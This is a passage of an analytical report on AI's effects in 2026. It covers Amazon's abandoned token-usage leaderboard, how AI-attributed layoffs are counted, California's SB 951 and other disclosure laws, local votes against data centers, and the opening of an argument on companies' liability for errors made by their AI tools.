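On May 29, Amazon shut down KiroRank. Treadwell said it had pushed up costs and told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to HRD's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Amazon said the leaderboard had never been a formal or approved tool. It now prefers "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This is harder to fake than a token count because the code has to ship. It may still be a poor measure of quality, since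 the changes that broke the store in March had also shipped.

Other companies also retreated from counting usage. An employee at Meta had built a similar leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", covering about 85,000 workers. It lasted only days after becoming public, Tom's Hardware reported. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the company had found no clear link between spending more on AI and delivering successful products, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. Uber had used up its annual budget for certain AI coding tools by April.

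Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, still wants engineers to use AI heavily. He said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 a year didn't use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells chips that process tokens.

In August, Amazon's head of human resources, Beth Galetti, celebrated writing 100,000 lines of code with AI after 25 years away from programming (Galetti (2026), *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*). Two months later, a memo to all of Amazon's software engineers called counts of tokens, tool adoption and code changes "deeply flawed" and warned that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz (2026)) includes the memo and a revised job guideline for judging engineers by their results for customers.

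The same memo defends the counts as measures, saying Amazon has found that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter". That correlation could exist without AI causing the better results, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner and would probably have released more good software anyway. The memo also tells engineers who haven't yet taken up AI to do so as soon as possible, so Amazon still wants them to use it even though it has changed how it judges them.

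*How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes how thousands of AI agents wrote all the code for a product that AWS released in November. The program imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. A bug in it could mislead developers who test their software with it, but it is much less likely to stop millions of people from placing orders than a faulty change to Amazon's store is.

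## Job cuts blamed on AI and the laws that make employers report them

US employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). In the same months of 2025, they blamed AI for 54,694. The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies hire to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Politicians, unions and journalists rely on its monthly count, which records what employers say about their cuts.

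### How Challenger counts

Challenger collects layoff announcements from US-based employers and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. It attributes a layoff to AI when the employer names AI as the reason. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that these attributions aren't an independent measure of what drove each cut. If an employer exaggerates AI's role, the total will be inflated.

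The count covers planned cuts, some of which will take years. In November 2026 Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most since at least 2012, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for much of the month's jump. Some of those jobs may disappear through retirement, and the company could still change the plan.

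AI-attributed cuts also come in bursts, as the table shows.

| Period | Cuts for which employers cited AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | nearly 21,000 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports that the November figure was the highest since May. Those two months accounted for about two-fifths of the 2026 total. In December 2025, employers blamed AI for only 142 cuts, so a single month's figure can make AI look like either a leading cause of layoffs or a trivial one.

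The rise in AI's share of announced cuts from 5% to 21% also has two causes. Employers blamed AI for 2.6 times as many cuts as in 2025, and they announced 41% fewer cuts overall, largely because government layoffs fell by 92%. If total cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%.

Even the full 142,393 cuts blamed on AI are few compared with ordinary turnover. Employers announced about 13,000 of them a month, less than 1% of the more than 1.5 million layoffs and discharges the Bureau of Labor Statistics typically records each month in the United States.

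*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's figures add up to roughly 193,000 by the same date. Both totals depend on companies' own explanations, so their similarity doesn't show that those explanations are right.

### Reasons to blame AI, and reasons not to

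Layoffs caused by weak sales are bad news for investors, but the same layoffs sound like good management if the company says AI now lets a smaller staff do the same work. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, 59% admitted to emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders", according to *SB 951* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a California bill. This is weak evidence, since hiring managers don't usually write layoff announcements and may have been guessing about the motives of those who do. Still, it is unusual for so many survey respondents to admit to spin.

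Executives can also mean different things when they blame AI for job cuts. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, cut about 4,000 jobs in February 2026, some 40% of the company. He wrote that business was strong and that AI tools, together with smaller and flatter teams, had changed how to run a company. He was claiming that AI can do some of the work. Oracle laid off 30,000 people in March to pay for AI infrastructure, according to the committee's analysis. Layoffs made for that reason don't depend on whether software can replace the staff. Andy Challenger, the chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in April that AI was taking "the money for those roles" regardless of whether it was taking the roles.

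Amazon's cuts show that whether layoffs are attributed to AI can depend on who describes them. Amazon said its January layoffs were meant to speed up decisions. In its letter supporting the bill, California's labor federation listed Amazon first among companies that announced AI-related cuts in 2025.

Companies also have reasons not to mention AI when they cut jobs. If they name a tool, staff may check whether it works, as they did with Commonwealth Bank's voice bot. Blaming AI may also frighten the remaining employees or annoy customers. Staff may be less willing to adopt AI if they hear that colleagues who did so trained their replacements. Nobody knows whether companies more often exaggerate AI's role or keep quiet about it, so Challenger's count could be too high or too low.

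Challenger's count misses jobs that disappear without a layoff, because a company announces no cut when it stops filling vacancies, cancels a job advertisement or lets a team shrink as people leave.

### What payroll records show about young workers

Economists can avoid relying on employers' explanations by counting jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll processor. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could in principle do, then compared employment in the most and least exposed occupations by age group.

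Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% in relative terms after late 2022. By July 2025, employment of software developers in that age group was nearly 20% below its peak. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, and young workers did better where people mostly use it as an assistant.

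A relative decline doesn't have to mean fewer jobs. Suppose a company employs 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs. If the other jobs stay at 100, a 13% relative decline leaves 87 in the exposed ones. If the other jobs grow to 110, the same relative decline leaves about 96, so the company would show the decline even if it had laid off hardly anyone.

The main dispute is over how much other changes around 2022 contributed to the fall in jobs for young developers. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, which made it expensive to finance projects that pay off years later, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A tax change that year also required companies to spread the deduction for software development over several years. All of this would have hurt young programmers even without AI. The timing also seems to weaken the AI explanation,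 because the jobs began to disappear around the time ChatGPT came out, before many companies could have reorganized around it.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen compare workers inside the same company in the same month, so if high interest rates lead a company to cut everyone by 5%, the comparison between staff who are exposed to AI and staff who aren't doesn't change. They also found similar results after leaving out technology companies. Their method accounts for shocks that affect a whole company equally, but not for those that affect some of its jobs more than others. A retailer short of cash might cancel its new app and keep its warehouse running, and its young programmers would then fare worse than its young warehouse staff for reasons unrelated to AI. The Federal Reserve started cutting rates in September 2024, and young developers' employment hadn't recovered by the following July.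 This gives some support to the AI explanation, though hiring can take a long time to respond.

Studies of the whole workforce found much less. Using the US government's monthly household survey, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) that the mix of occupations had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's launch than in the early years of the internet, and that the change had begun before the launch. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to government records of pay and hours. It found no significant effect on pay or hours in any occupation, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

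These results don't necessarily conflict with the payroll study. If young people in highly exposed occupations were 1% of all workers, a 13% drop in their jobs would reduce total employment by 0.13%, which would be hard to detect in a survey of the whole workforce. The Danish study mostly follows people who already had jobs, while in the US, the people harmed seem to be those looking for their first job. Denmark also has different labor laws and a different technology industry. All three studies use data from 2025 or earlier, so they provide little evidence about the much more capable tools that companies bought in 2026.

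### The evidence from 2026

Goldman's economists estimated in June 2026 that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by a net 11,000 or so jobs a month. They count an average of about 5,000 layoffs a month attributed to AI since May 2023. If their model is right, AI is reducing employment by more than the announced layoffs, which fits the idea that much of the effect comes through reduced hiring. However, the first figure is a model estimate, and the two figures cover different periods.

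Lichtenberg reports that by December, Goldman saw AI holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Industries that use more AI tended to have weaker job growth and higher unemployment, and the relationship was statistically significant. But the industries that adopt AI fastest are also the ones that overhired in 2021, so the interest-rate dispute applies here too. Unemployment among young technology workers has risen and is now above the rate for technology workers as a whole.

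The same note estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centers have grown by 319,000 more than the normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the layoffs from this figure doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because the layoff figure leaves out hiring freezes, the construction work is temporary, and few laid-off workers such as copywriters move into trades such as electrical work.

Unemployment claims are another check that doesn't depend on what employers say. A California tracker has found no statewide surge in claims from workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, although claims have risen among some college-educated workers, according to KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026). Claims can't show much about new graduates, because people generally need a work history to qualify for benefits. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-market data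 company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labor data doesn't show AI replacing workers en masse.

On this evidence, some young people in exposed occupations had probably lost jobs to AI by 2026, but AI had not caused mass unemployment. The number of jobs lost is very uncertain, and the estimates are far below what most Americans expect for the coming decades. A small effect so far does not rule out a large one later.

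### Rehiring

There is little good data behind the popular stories of companies that fired people for AI and then begged them to return. Visier, which sells software for analyzing workforces, reported in 2025 that about 5% of laid-off employees at 142 companies had later gone back to the same employer. The rate had been fairly stable since 2018, with a small recent rise. Because it covers every kind of layoff, it can't show that companies regret AI cuts in particular, but it does limit how common returns after AI layoffs could have been at those companies.

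Orgvue, another workforce software company, surveyed business leaders the same year. Thirty-nine percent said they had made staff redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted making wrong decisions about redundancies. A manager can regret a layoff without reversing it, or regret having chosen the wrong people, so the survey is weak evidence of rehiring, though reporters often cite it that way.

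The two best-known reversals, at Commonwealth Bank and Klarna, wouldn't appear in a rehiring rate, because neither company is known to have brought back former employees. Companies can also replace laid-off employees with cheaper ones abroad or with a supplier's staff. A useful study would track jobs instead of people, checking whether a company that blamed AI for cutting a role advertised a similar one within a year or two. California's new layoff notices could make that easier, because employers will have to list the occupations they are cutting.

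### What the layoff-notice laws require

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to warn staff and government officials before a mass layoff or plant closing, so that workers have time to look for work or retrain. Several states have their own versions with lower thresholds. The table gives the rules for layoffs at a site that stays open.

| | Federal law | New York | California |
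|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 100 or more full-time employees | 50 or more full-time employees in the state | Sites with 75 or more people |
| Size of layoff | 500 people, or 50 if they are at least a third of the site | 250 people, or 25 if they are at least a third of the site | 50 people within 30 days |
| Notice | 60 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Information on AI | None | A question on the form since 2025 | A detailed statement from January 1, 2027 |

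In 2025, New York's Department of Labor became the first to ask employers, on its layoff notice form, whether AI or automation played a part. Giella reports that as of December 2026, no employer had filed a notice citing AI.

California's Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on September 30, 2026. It adds a duty to the state's existing WARN law without changing the law's thresholds, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), a summary by the law firm Littler, confirms that the notice period and penalties also stay the same. The new duty applies when an employer already has to give notice of a mass layoff, a closure or a move of at least 100 miles, and an AI system or other automated technology "replacing or automating employment positions" caused it "in whole or in substantial part".

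Such an employer must put the sentence "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. It must also state the number of layoffs substantially due to the technology, their occupations and locations, the job functions the technology will take over, and the category of AI or other technology. The state's Employment Development Department will publish summaries of these notices and a statewide total every quarter.

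Under California's usual rule, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, because the statute contains no start date or urgency clause. KQED also gives that date, but Giella gives July 2027.

The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This covers a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The reporting duty also extends to "other automated technology", so the breadth of this definition matters less. A warehouse that replaces pickers with conventional robots has to file the same notice as a call center that installs a language model. Readers of the quarterly totals will therefore need to check the technology listed before calling them AI layoffs.

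The bill started out much stronger. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that an early draft would have required 90 days' notice of any technological displacement affecting 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. Displaced workers at companies with more than 100 staff would have had the first chance at other jobs there. Employers would have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. A summer draft also covered independent contractors and would have made employers name the company that sold them the AI.

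None of this survived. The loss of the hiring notice matters most for measuring displacement, because the best evidence of harm concerns people whom companies never hired. Legislators replaced the notice with a report on AI and hiring, which the Employment Development Department must deliver by January 1, 2028. Leaving out contractors also matters, because a company that outsources its customer service, as Klarna did, could end hundreds of positions without filing anything itself.

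Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which took effect in October 2026, requires companies to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring or other employment decisions, according to Giella. Companies must also state in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.

### How New York can have none and the country 142,393

Giella suggests that either AI isn't driving layoffs in New York or employers aren't reporting the reason accurately. There are other possible explanations, and several probably apply at once.

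Chance is a plausible explanation for the lack of New York notices citing AI only if AI-attributed layoffs come from very few employers. In mid-2026 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, put the number of notices since the change at more than 160. If each had a 5% chance of citing AI, the chance that none of 160 would do so is about one in 3,700. But Challenger counts jobs, and most of them come from a few huge announcements. If only one employer in 100 blames AI, there is a 20% chance that none of 160 notices would mention it.

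Many job cuts attributed to AI don't require a notice in New York. Suppose a bank with 2,000 people in its Manhattan office tells investors that AI will let it cut 200 support jobs there. That is below New York's threshold of 250 and only a tenth of the site, so the bank doesn't have to file, though it would in California. A company can also spread its cuts over many states or several years, as Procter & Gamble's plan would allow.

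Challenger's count can include layoffs that the question on the form doesn't cover. If a company lays people off to pay for data centers and cites AI in its announcement, Challenger can count those cuts, but the company's lawyers could reasonably leave the box on the form blank because no technology has taken over the work. The same would be true under California's wording, so the state's quarterly totals should be lower than a count based on announcements, even if every employer reports honestly.

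Investor calls and layoff notices also have different audiences. Among information technology companies in the Russell 3000, an index of US shares, more than half of those that reported third-quarter results mentioned AI and labor together on their calls with investors. Talking about AI on such a call does a company no harm and may raise its share price. A layoff notice goes to the workers, the state and the local mayor, any of whom may object, and the company gains nothing from ticking the box. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

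The national figure is probably inflated by companies that like to talk about AI. New York's count of zero is almost certainly too low, because at least some of the state's large employers must have cut jobs partly due to automation since 2025 without saying so in their notices.

### Is "caused by AI" too vague to apply?

Business groups opposed SB 951 partly because they argued that nobody can say what caused a layoff. The bill at that point covered only layoffs caused "in whole" by AI. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group called that "nearly impossible to establish", because economic conditions, budgets, reorganization and demand all interact with technology, and it cited New York's empty record as proof. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that hardly any layoff would be due to AI alone. Its remedy was to widen the test to "in whole or in substantial part".

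Suppose a company lays off 100 support staff: 40 because a chatbot now answers customers' questions, 30 because sales have fallen and 30 because it is closing a product line. Under the old wording, the company could have reported nothing, on the grounds that AI didn't cause the whole layoff. Under the final wording, AI is very likely a substantial part of the cause, so the company would have to report the 40.

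Real cases will be messier, since a manager may decide to cut 100 people first and work out afterwards which tasks the chatbot could take over. The statute doesn't define "substantial". A sensible test would be whether the company would have cut the job at that time without the technology, but a manager's honest answer might well be "maybe". The objection still has force in such cases, and lawyers will presumably advise companies to file nothing when in doubt.

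It is weaker as an argument against having any rule. Employers already explain layoffs to investors, reporters and their own staff, and they seem to have less trouble identifying the causes then. A chief executive who wrote what Dorsey wrote in February would have trouble telling California that AI played no substantial part. The requirement to list job functions also helps, because a company that cited AI only to impress investors will find it hard to say what the AI is going to do. Magrini advises employers to begin with a specific problem and test whether AI solves it, and a company that has done so should be able to fill in the form.

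Supporters mainly argued that the state needs the data. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, called it a "small, but crucial first step" and said lawmakers could combine the notices with other research. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies replied that the legislature should wait for the review of the WARN law that Newsom had ordered in May. The Assembly passed the bill 56 to 15 on August 31.

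Better wording won't change employers' incentives. SB 951 adds no penalty for an employer who blames a layoff on the economy when AI was the reason, and workers will seldom have the documents to prove otherwise. Private employers in California generally don't need a good reason to lay someone off, so workers there who suspect that the chatbot named in a layoff notice doesn't work can't contest the layoff on that ground the way Commonwealth Bank's staff could.

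### Bills still waiting in December 2026

Congress has not passed a national rule. Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and three House members from both parties introduced a version in June 2026. Under both bills, companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI, and the department would publish the results. Hawley says AI is already replacing American workers and cites forecasts of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years, while Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who sponsors the House bill, says nobody yet knows "when, how or to what extent" AI will change the workforce.

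New York's legislature passed a more ambitious bill, the AI Labor Information Act, in its end-of-session rush in June, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). It would apply to publicly traded corporations and to businesses with more than 50 employees that operate in the state. Each year they would have to report how many employees AI had displaced, how many working hours it had removed, how many jobs and hours it had added, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). They would also have to explain why they use AI, who oversees it and how they manage its risks.

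An annual report would capture most of what a layoff notice misses. It wouldn't depend on an employer cutting 25 or 250 people at once, and it would include unfilled jobs and new ones, so employers who think AI creates work could show it. It would still rely on companies to decide what AI caused, and counting the people a company didn't hire is harder than counting those it dismissed. In late August, the bill's sponsors, Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assemblymember Harry Bronson, were urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. Giella's December 3 account of state laws on AI layoffs doesn't list it among those in force.

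## Local votes against data centers in the United States

Language models run in data centers, which are buildings full of servers that use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water for cooling. A developer usually needs a local government to rezone land, annex it or grant a tax break, and in many places residents can force a public vote on such decisions by collecting signatures. People usually have no such say over layoffs or a bank's decision to install a chatbot.

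In February 2026, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the decision and submitted 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Some opponents try to unseat officials instead. A man in North Carolina told commissioners "We will primary you" when they approved a data center near his home, and in March he defeated a four-term incumbent, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026).

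MultiState, which tracks legislation, links the spread of local ballot measures to Maine, where Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centers. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed what Katzenberger (2026) calls the nation's first anti-data-center referendum. Two months later, Monterey Park, California, banned data centers by 10,321 votes to 1,362. Some petitions never reached the ballot, including one in Independence, Missouri, where a judge ruled that residents couldn't hold a referendum on tax incentives for a data center.

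### The results of November 3

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters sided against data centers on 40 of the measures. They approved 27 that limited or opposed data centers, including five full bans, and defeated 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. Ohio had 21 of the measures.

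Other counts are higher, mostly because people disagree about which measures to include. In *Data Center Doldrums*, Lundry (2026) counted 47 measures, and the side favoring restrictions won 46 of them. Much of the difference seems to come from Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums and Bonatesta lists three. The table uses Lundry's count.

| Kind of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
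|---|---|---|
| Bond requirement for developers seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size, mostly 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
| Rules for approving large developments | 5 | 51% |

Lundry argues that the words "data center" on the ballot mattered, because support for restrictions averaged 76% where they appeared and 64% in the nine measures where they didn't. But five of those nine were the approval rules in the last row, so the other four must have averaged about 80%. Those four were probably Wilmington's rezonings, where most voters presumably knew what the land was for. Voters seem to have cared less about the wording than about whether they could picture a data center.

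National polls also show majority opposition to data centers. The polls are useful because the results of the local measures, 40 wins out of 41, don't show national opinion. Many of those votes took place where residents were already fighting a project. Gallup found earlier in 2026 that about 71% of adults opposed building data centers in their area, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics*. The NBC, AP and CBS surveys of midterm voters each found that about three-quarters were opposed.

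The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people near Fargo. Its voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved a large industrial project. Some headlines called this a vote in favor of data centers, but Harwood's voters were never asked whether they wanted one. The rule would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital already had permission to build there, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). Mayor Blake Hankey said the rule would have covered other businesses too and been a financial burden on a small city. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that the rule's supporters said a campaign against it played a major role in its defeat.

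### Janesville's $450 million rule

Janesville, Wisconsin, owns the site of a General Motors plant that closed in 2008. The developer Viridian Partners proposed to replace the plant with 11 data center buildings that would draw 800 megawatts and cost $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia News. Opponents responded with a ballot initiative that requires the city to win a referendum before it can lease, sell or transfer the site, or approve development there, for any project that would cost more than $450 million.

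A plan for a data center in Janesville failed before the election, but 62.82% of voters still approved the initiative limiting data centers, according to unofficial results in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave* (Schulz, 2026).

Developers can still propose a data center on the old GM land in Janesville and try to persuade voters, or build one elsewhere in the city without a referendum under this rule. The rule would also require a referendum on a $500 million car factory on the GM land, a type of project few residents were campaigning against. Grove City, Ohio, chose thresholds closer to what neighbors complain about. Its new rule requires a vote on any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or need over half a million gallons of water daily, according to Bonatesta.

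Business groups opposed the Janesville measure because the site already needs $30 million of environmental cleanup. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce, which had also sued to block Port Washington's referendum, said uncertainty over a vote could push investment elsewhere. That worry is reasonable, since a developer would have to pay for detailed plans and might then lose the vote. But a company that can spend more than $450 million can probably afford to make its case to the town.

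### How much the votes stopped

Several of the measures came too late to stop the project that prompted them. Wilmington's voters overturned all four rezonings by about 80%, months after the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed. The organizing before the vote may have mattered more than the vote itself, though local reporting doesn't establish why either deal failed.

In Boulder City, Nevada, nearly 71% of voters refused to allow data centers on city-owned land. By then the company Townsite Solar 2 had withdrawn its request to build there and moved its plans to nearby federal land, according to *Boulder City Data Center Fight Shifts To Federal Land* (Sheehan, 2026). The federal Bureau of Land Management approved the data center without involving the city, and the city appealed. A judge paused the project in September, partly because its focus had changed since 2023, according to *Judge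 orders pause on Boulder City data center* (Milliken, 2026). A local ballot has little power over federal land, so the court case may matter more to the project than the vote.

Other votes had more effect. In Trenton, Ohio, voters limited new data centers to 25 megawatts, about a thirtieth of what the Janesville data center would have used. The result blocks the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data center and puts in doubt one that Prologis is already building, according to *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026). Ashville, also in Ohio, threw out the terms guiding its negotiations with the developer EdgeConneX over two data centers and a gas plant.

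### Are the votes about AI?

Many of people's reasons for objecting to a data center would apply even if it weren't used for AI. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists water and electricity use, the amount of land, and noise from cooling systems and generators.

Higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers in a TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters nationally in late October. Twenty-three percent named bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the power grid and 13% water use. The low percentages suggest that each person could pick only one worry, so some of those who chose bills may also dislike AI. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer that voters object to data centers because of electricity bills rather than because of AI.

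A Stockton University poll offers a better test, because OpenAI didn't pay for it and it doesn't rely on people explaining their motives. New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. A chatbot can take someone's job or give bad medical advice wherever its servers are, so people who oppose data centers mainly because of AI should oppose them everywhere. At most 40% did, and that 40% includes people who object on other grounds, such as the climate. The other 25 points of local opposition must come mostly from concerns about living nearby.

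The Illinois advisory votes are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In Joliet, nearly 80% voted no on a question that NBC Chicago described as concerning data centers "to power artificial intelligence technology". In four Illinois townships that voted on data centers in general, between 74% and 83% voted no (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). Mentioning AI doesn't seem to have made much difference, though Joliet's voters probably knew what the buildings were for anyway.

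In the CBS exit poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, a gap of 25 points. The gap between the parties was nine points when YouGov asked in May whether AI was moving too fast. Democratic candidates had spent the fall tying Republicans to data centers, which may have made opposition to the centers more partisan than worry about AI.

I think most of these votes were about local costs and who gets to decide, and that hostility to AI was a smaller reason. Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for openness about data center projects, told Schulz that people were tired of learning about data centers "way after the fact". People who object to being made to use AI in their search results or at work have a similar complaint, that nobody asked them.

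Dislike of AI could also affect these votes without being anyone's main reason for opposing a data center. A town may put up with a noisy factory if it values what the factory makes, but residents who expect AI to do more harm than good have less reason to accept higher electricity bills for it. In *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, Brookings calls data centers a "convenient proxy" for wider debates. That description is fair as long as votes on data centers aren't treated as a direct measure of opinion on chatbots.

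### Did data centers decide the midterms?

Whether data centers appear to have swung the midterms depends heavily on how pollsters asked about them. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of respondents called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, compared with 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living. In TrueDot's survey, 3% named data centers as their most important issue.

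TrueDot also tested the effect of question wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all before asking how much, and only 33% reported any influence. People seem willing to say an issue influenced their vote unless they first get an easy chance to say it didn't.

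*Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?* (Heath, 2026) reports that Boulder City voters rejected a data center on the same day they re-elected a mayor who had been open to one. Registered Republicans outnumber Democrats there by more than two to one. Evidently, voters could oppose the data center without changing their minds about candidates.

### Taxes, jobs and $10,000 offers

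Data centers can bring a town construction work, new infrastructure and property tax. If a town taxed property at 1% of its value, $1 billion of taxable buildings would bring in $10 million a year. How much of that the town receives depends on the deal. Port Washington's referendum concerned districts in which the extra tax from a new development first repays the cost of the roads, pipes and other infrastructure that serve it. Voters there must now approve any such district worth more than $10 million.

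Letting each town decide also creates a problem. If 65% of people oppose a data center in their own town, and every town votes accordingly, nobody builds any, even though as many people favor data centers nationally as oppose them. Airports and landfills raise the same problem, and the usual answer is to pay the people who live next to them.

Donald Trump took up that idea in October, urging companies to pay communities or individuals a "dividend". In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint proposed to pay residents $10,000 each, and some compared the offer to a bribe. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports on an October poll that asked 2,500 registered voters what one-time payment they would accept for a data center near them. A majority would refuse any amount. Among the rest, the median was around $10,000.

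This suggests that opposition is not only about electricity bills. If a data center added $20 a month to a household's bill, $10,000 would cover the increase for more than 40 years. People who refuse any sum must be worried about something else, such as noise, their town's character or AI, or they don't trust the company to pay. But the survey's offer was hypothetical, and some of them would probably accept a real payment.

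### The effect on AI so far

Developers canceled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, Axios reported, using figures from Heatmap Pro. Some increase is expected during a record building boom, because if developers propose twice as many projects and the same share fail, cancellations double even if opposition doesn't grow. Still, Morgan Stanley's analysts, who have little reason to exaggerate protesters' influence, called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint" on the buildout.

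States can restrict data centers far more than towns can. New York imposed a one-year pause on construction in July 2026. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship in November after promising to halt new projects, and shares in AI and data center companies fell sharply. Her pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned data centers, according to an estimate by the energy news site Cleanview in Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026). That is about 110 times the size of Janesville's project. The actual effect depends on how she carries out the pause, and developers abandon many planned projects anyway.

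None of this has visibly slowed the rollout of AI tools. The share of US employees using AI at work rose slightly between February and August, and a town that bans data centers can still use a chatbot whose servers are in another state. Opponents have mostly made it slower and more expensive to add data center capacity. If they keep winning, a shortage of capacity would affect both existing tools and the training of new models, so AI companies might have to raise prices or limit use. Three more local measures were due for a vote in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota, that would prohibit data centers.

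## Who is legally responsible when an AI tool is wrong

The public cannot vote on a chatbot the way Janesville residents could vote on a data center. Someone who loses money or a reputation because of an AI tool's error can complain, stop using it or sue. Suing is slow, and courts have so far issued only a handful of rulings, but it is the only one of the three that lets an outsider decide whether the company must act. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused or to stop causing it. It goes further than the new layoff-notice laws, which only require companies to disclose AI's part in a decision.

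### The argument that companies should pay

The argument that companies should answer for their rollouts goes roughly like this:

1. A company that releases an AI tool chooses when to release it and to whom.
2. Only the company can fix the tool, limit it or withdraw it.
3. The company profits from the release.
4. Other people bear the cost of the tool's errors.
5. Whoever chooses a risk, controls it and profits from it should pay when it harms somebody else.
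6. So the company should pay for the harm its tool's errors cause.

An old moral principle holds that people should pay for the damage their dangerous activities cause, even if they were careful. Many countries apply it by law to people who keep wild animals or blast rock for a living.

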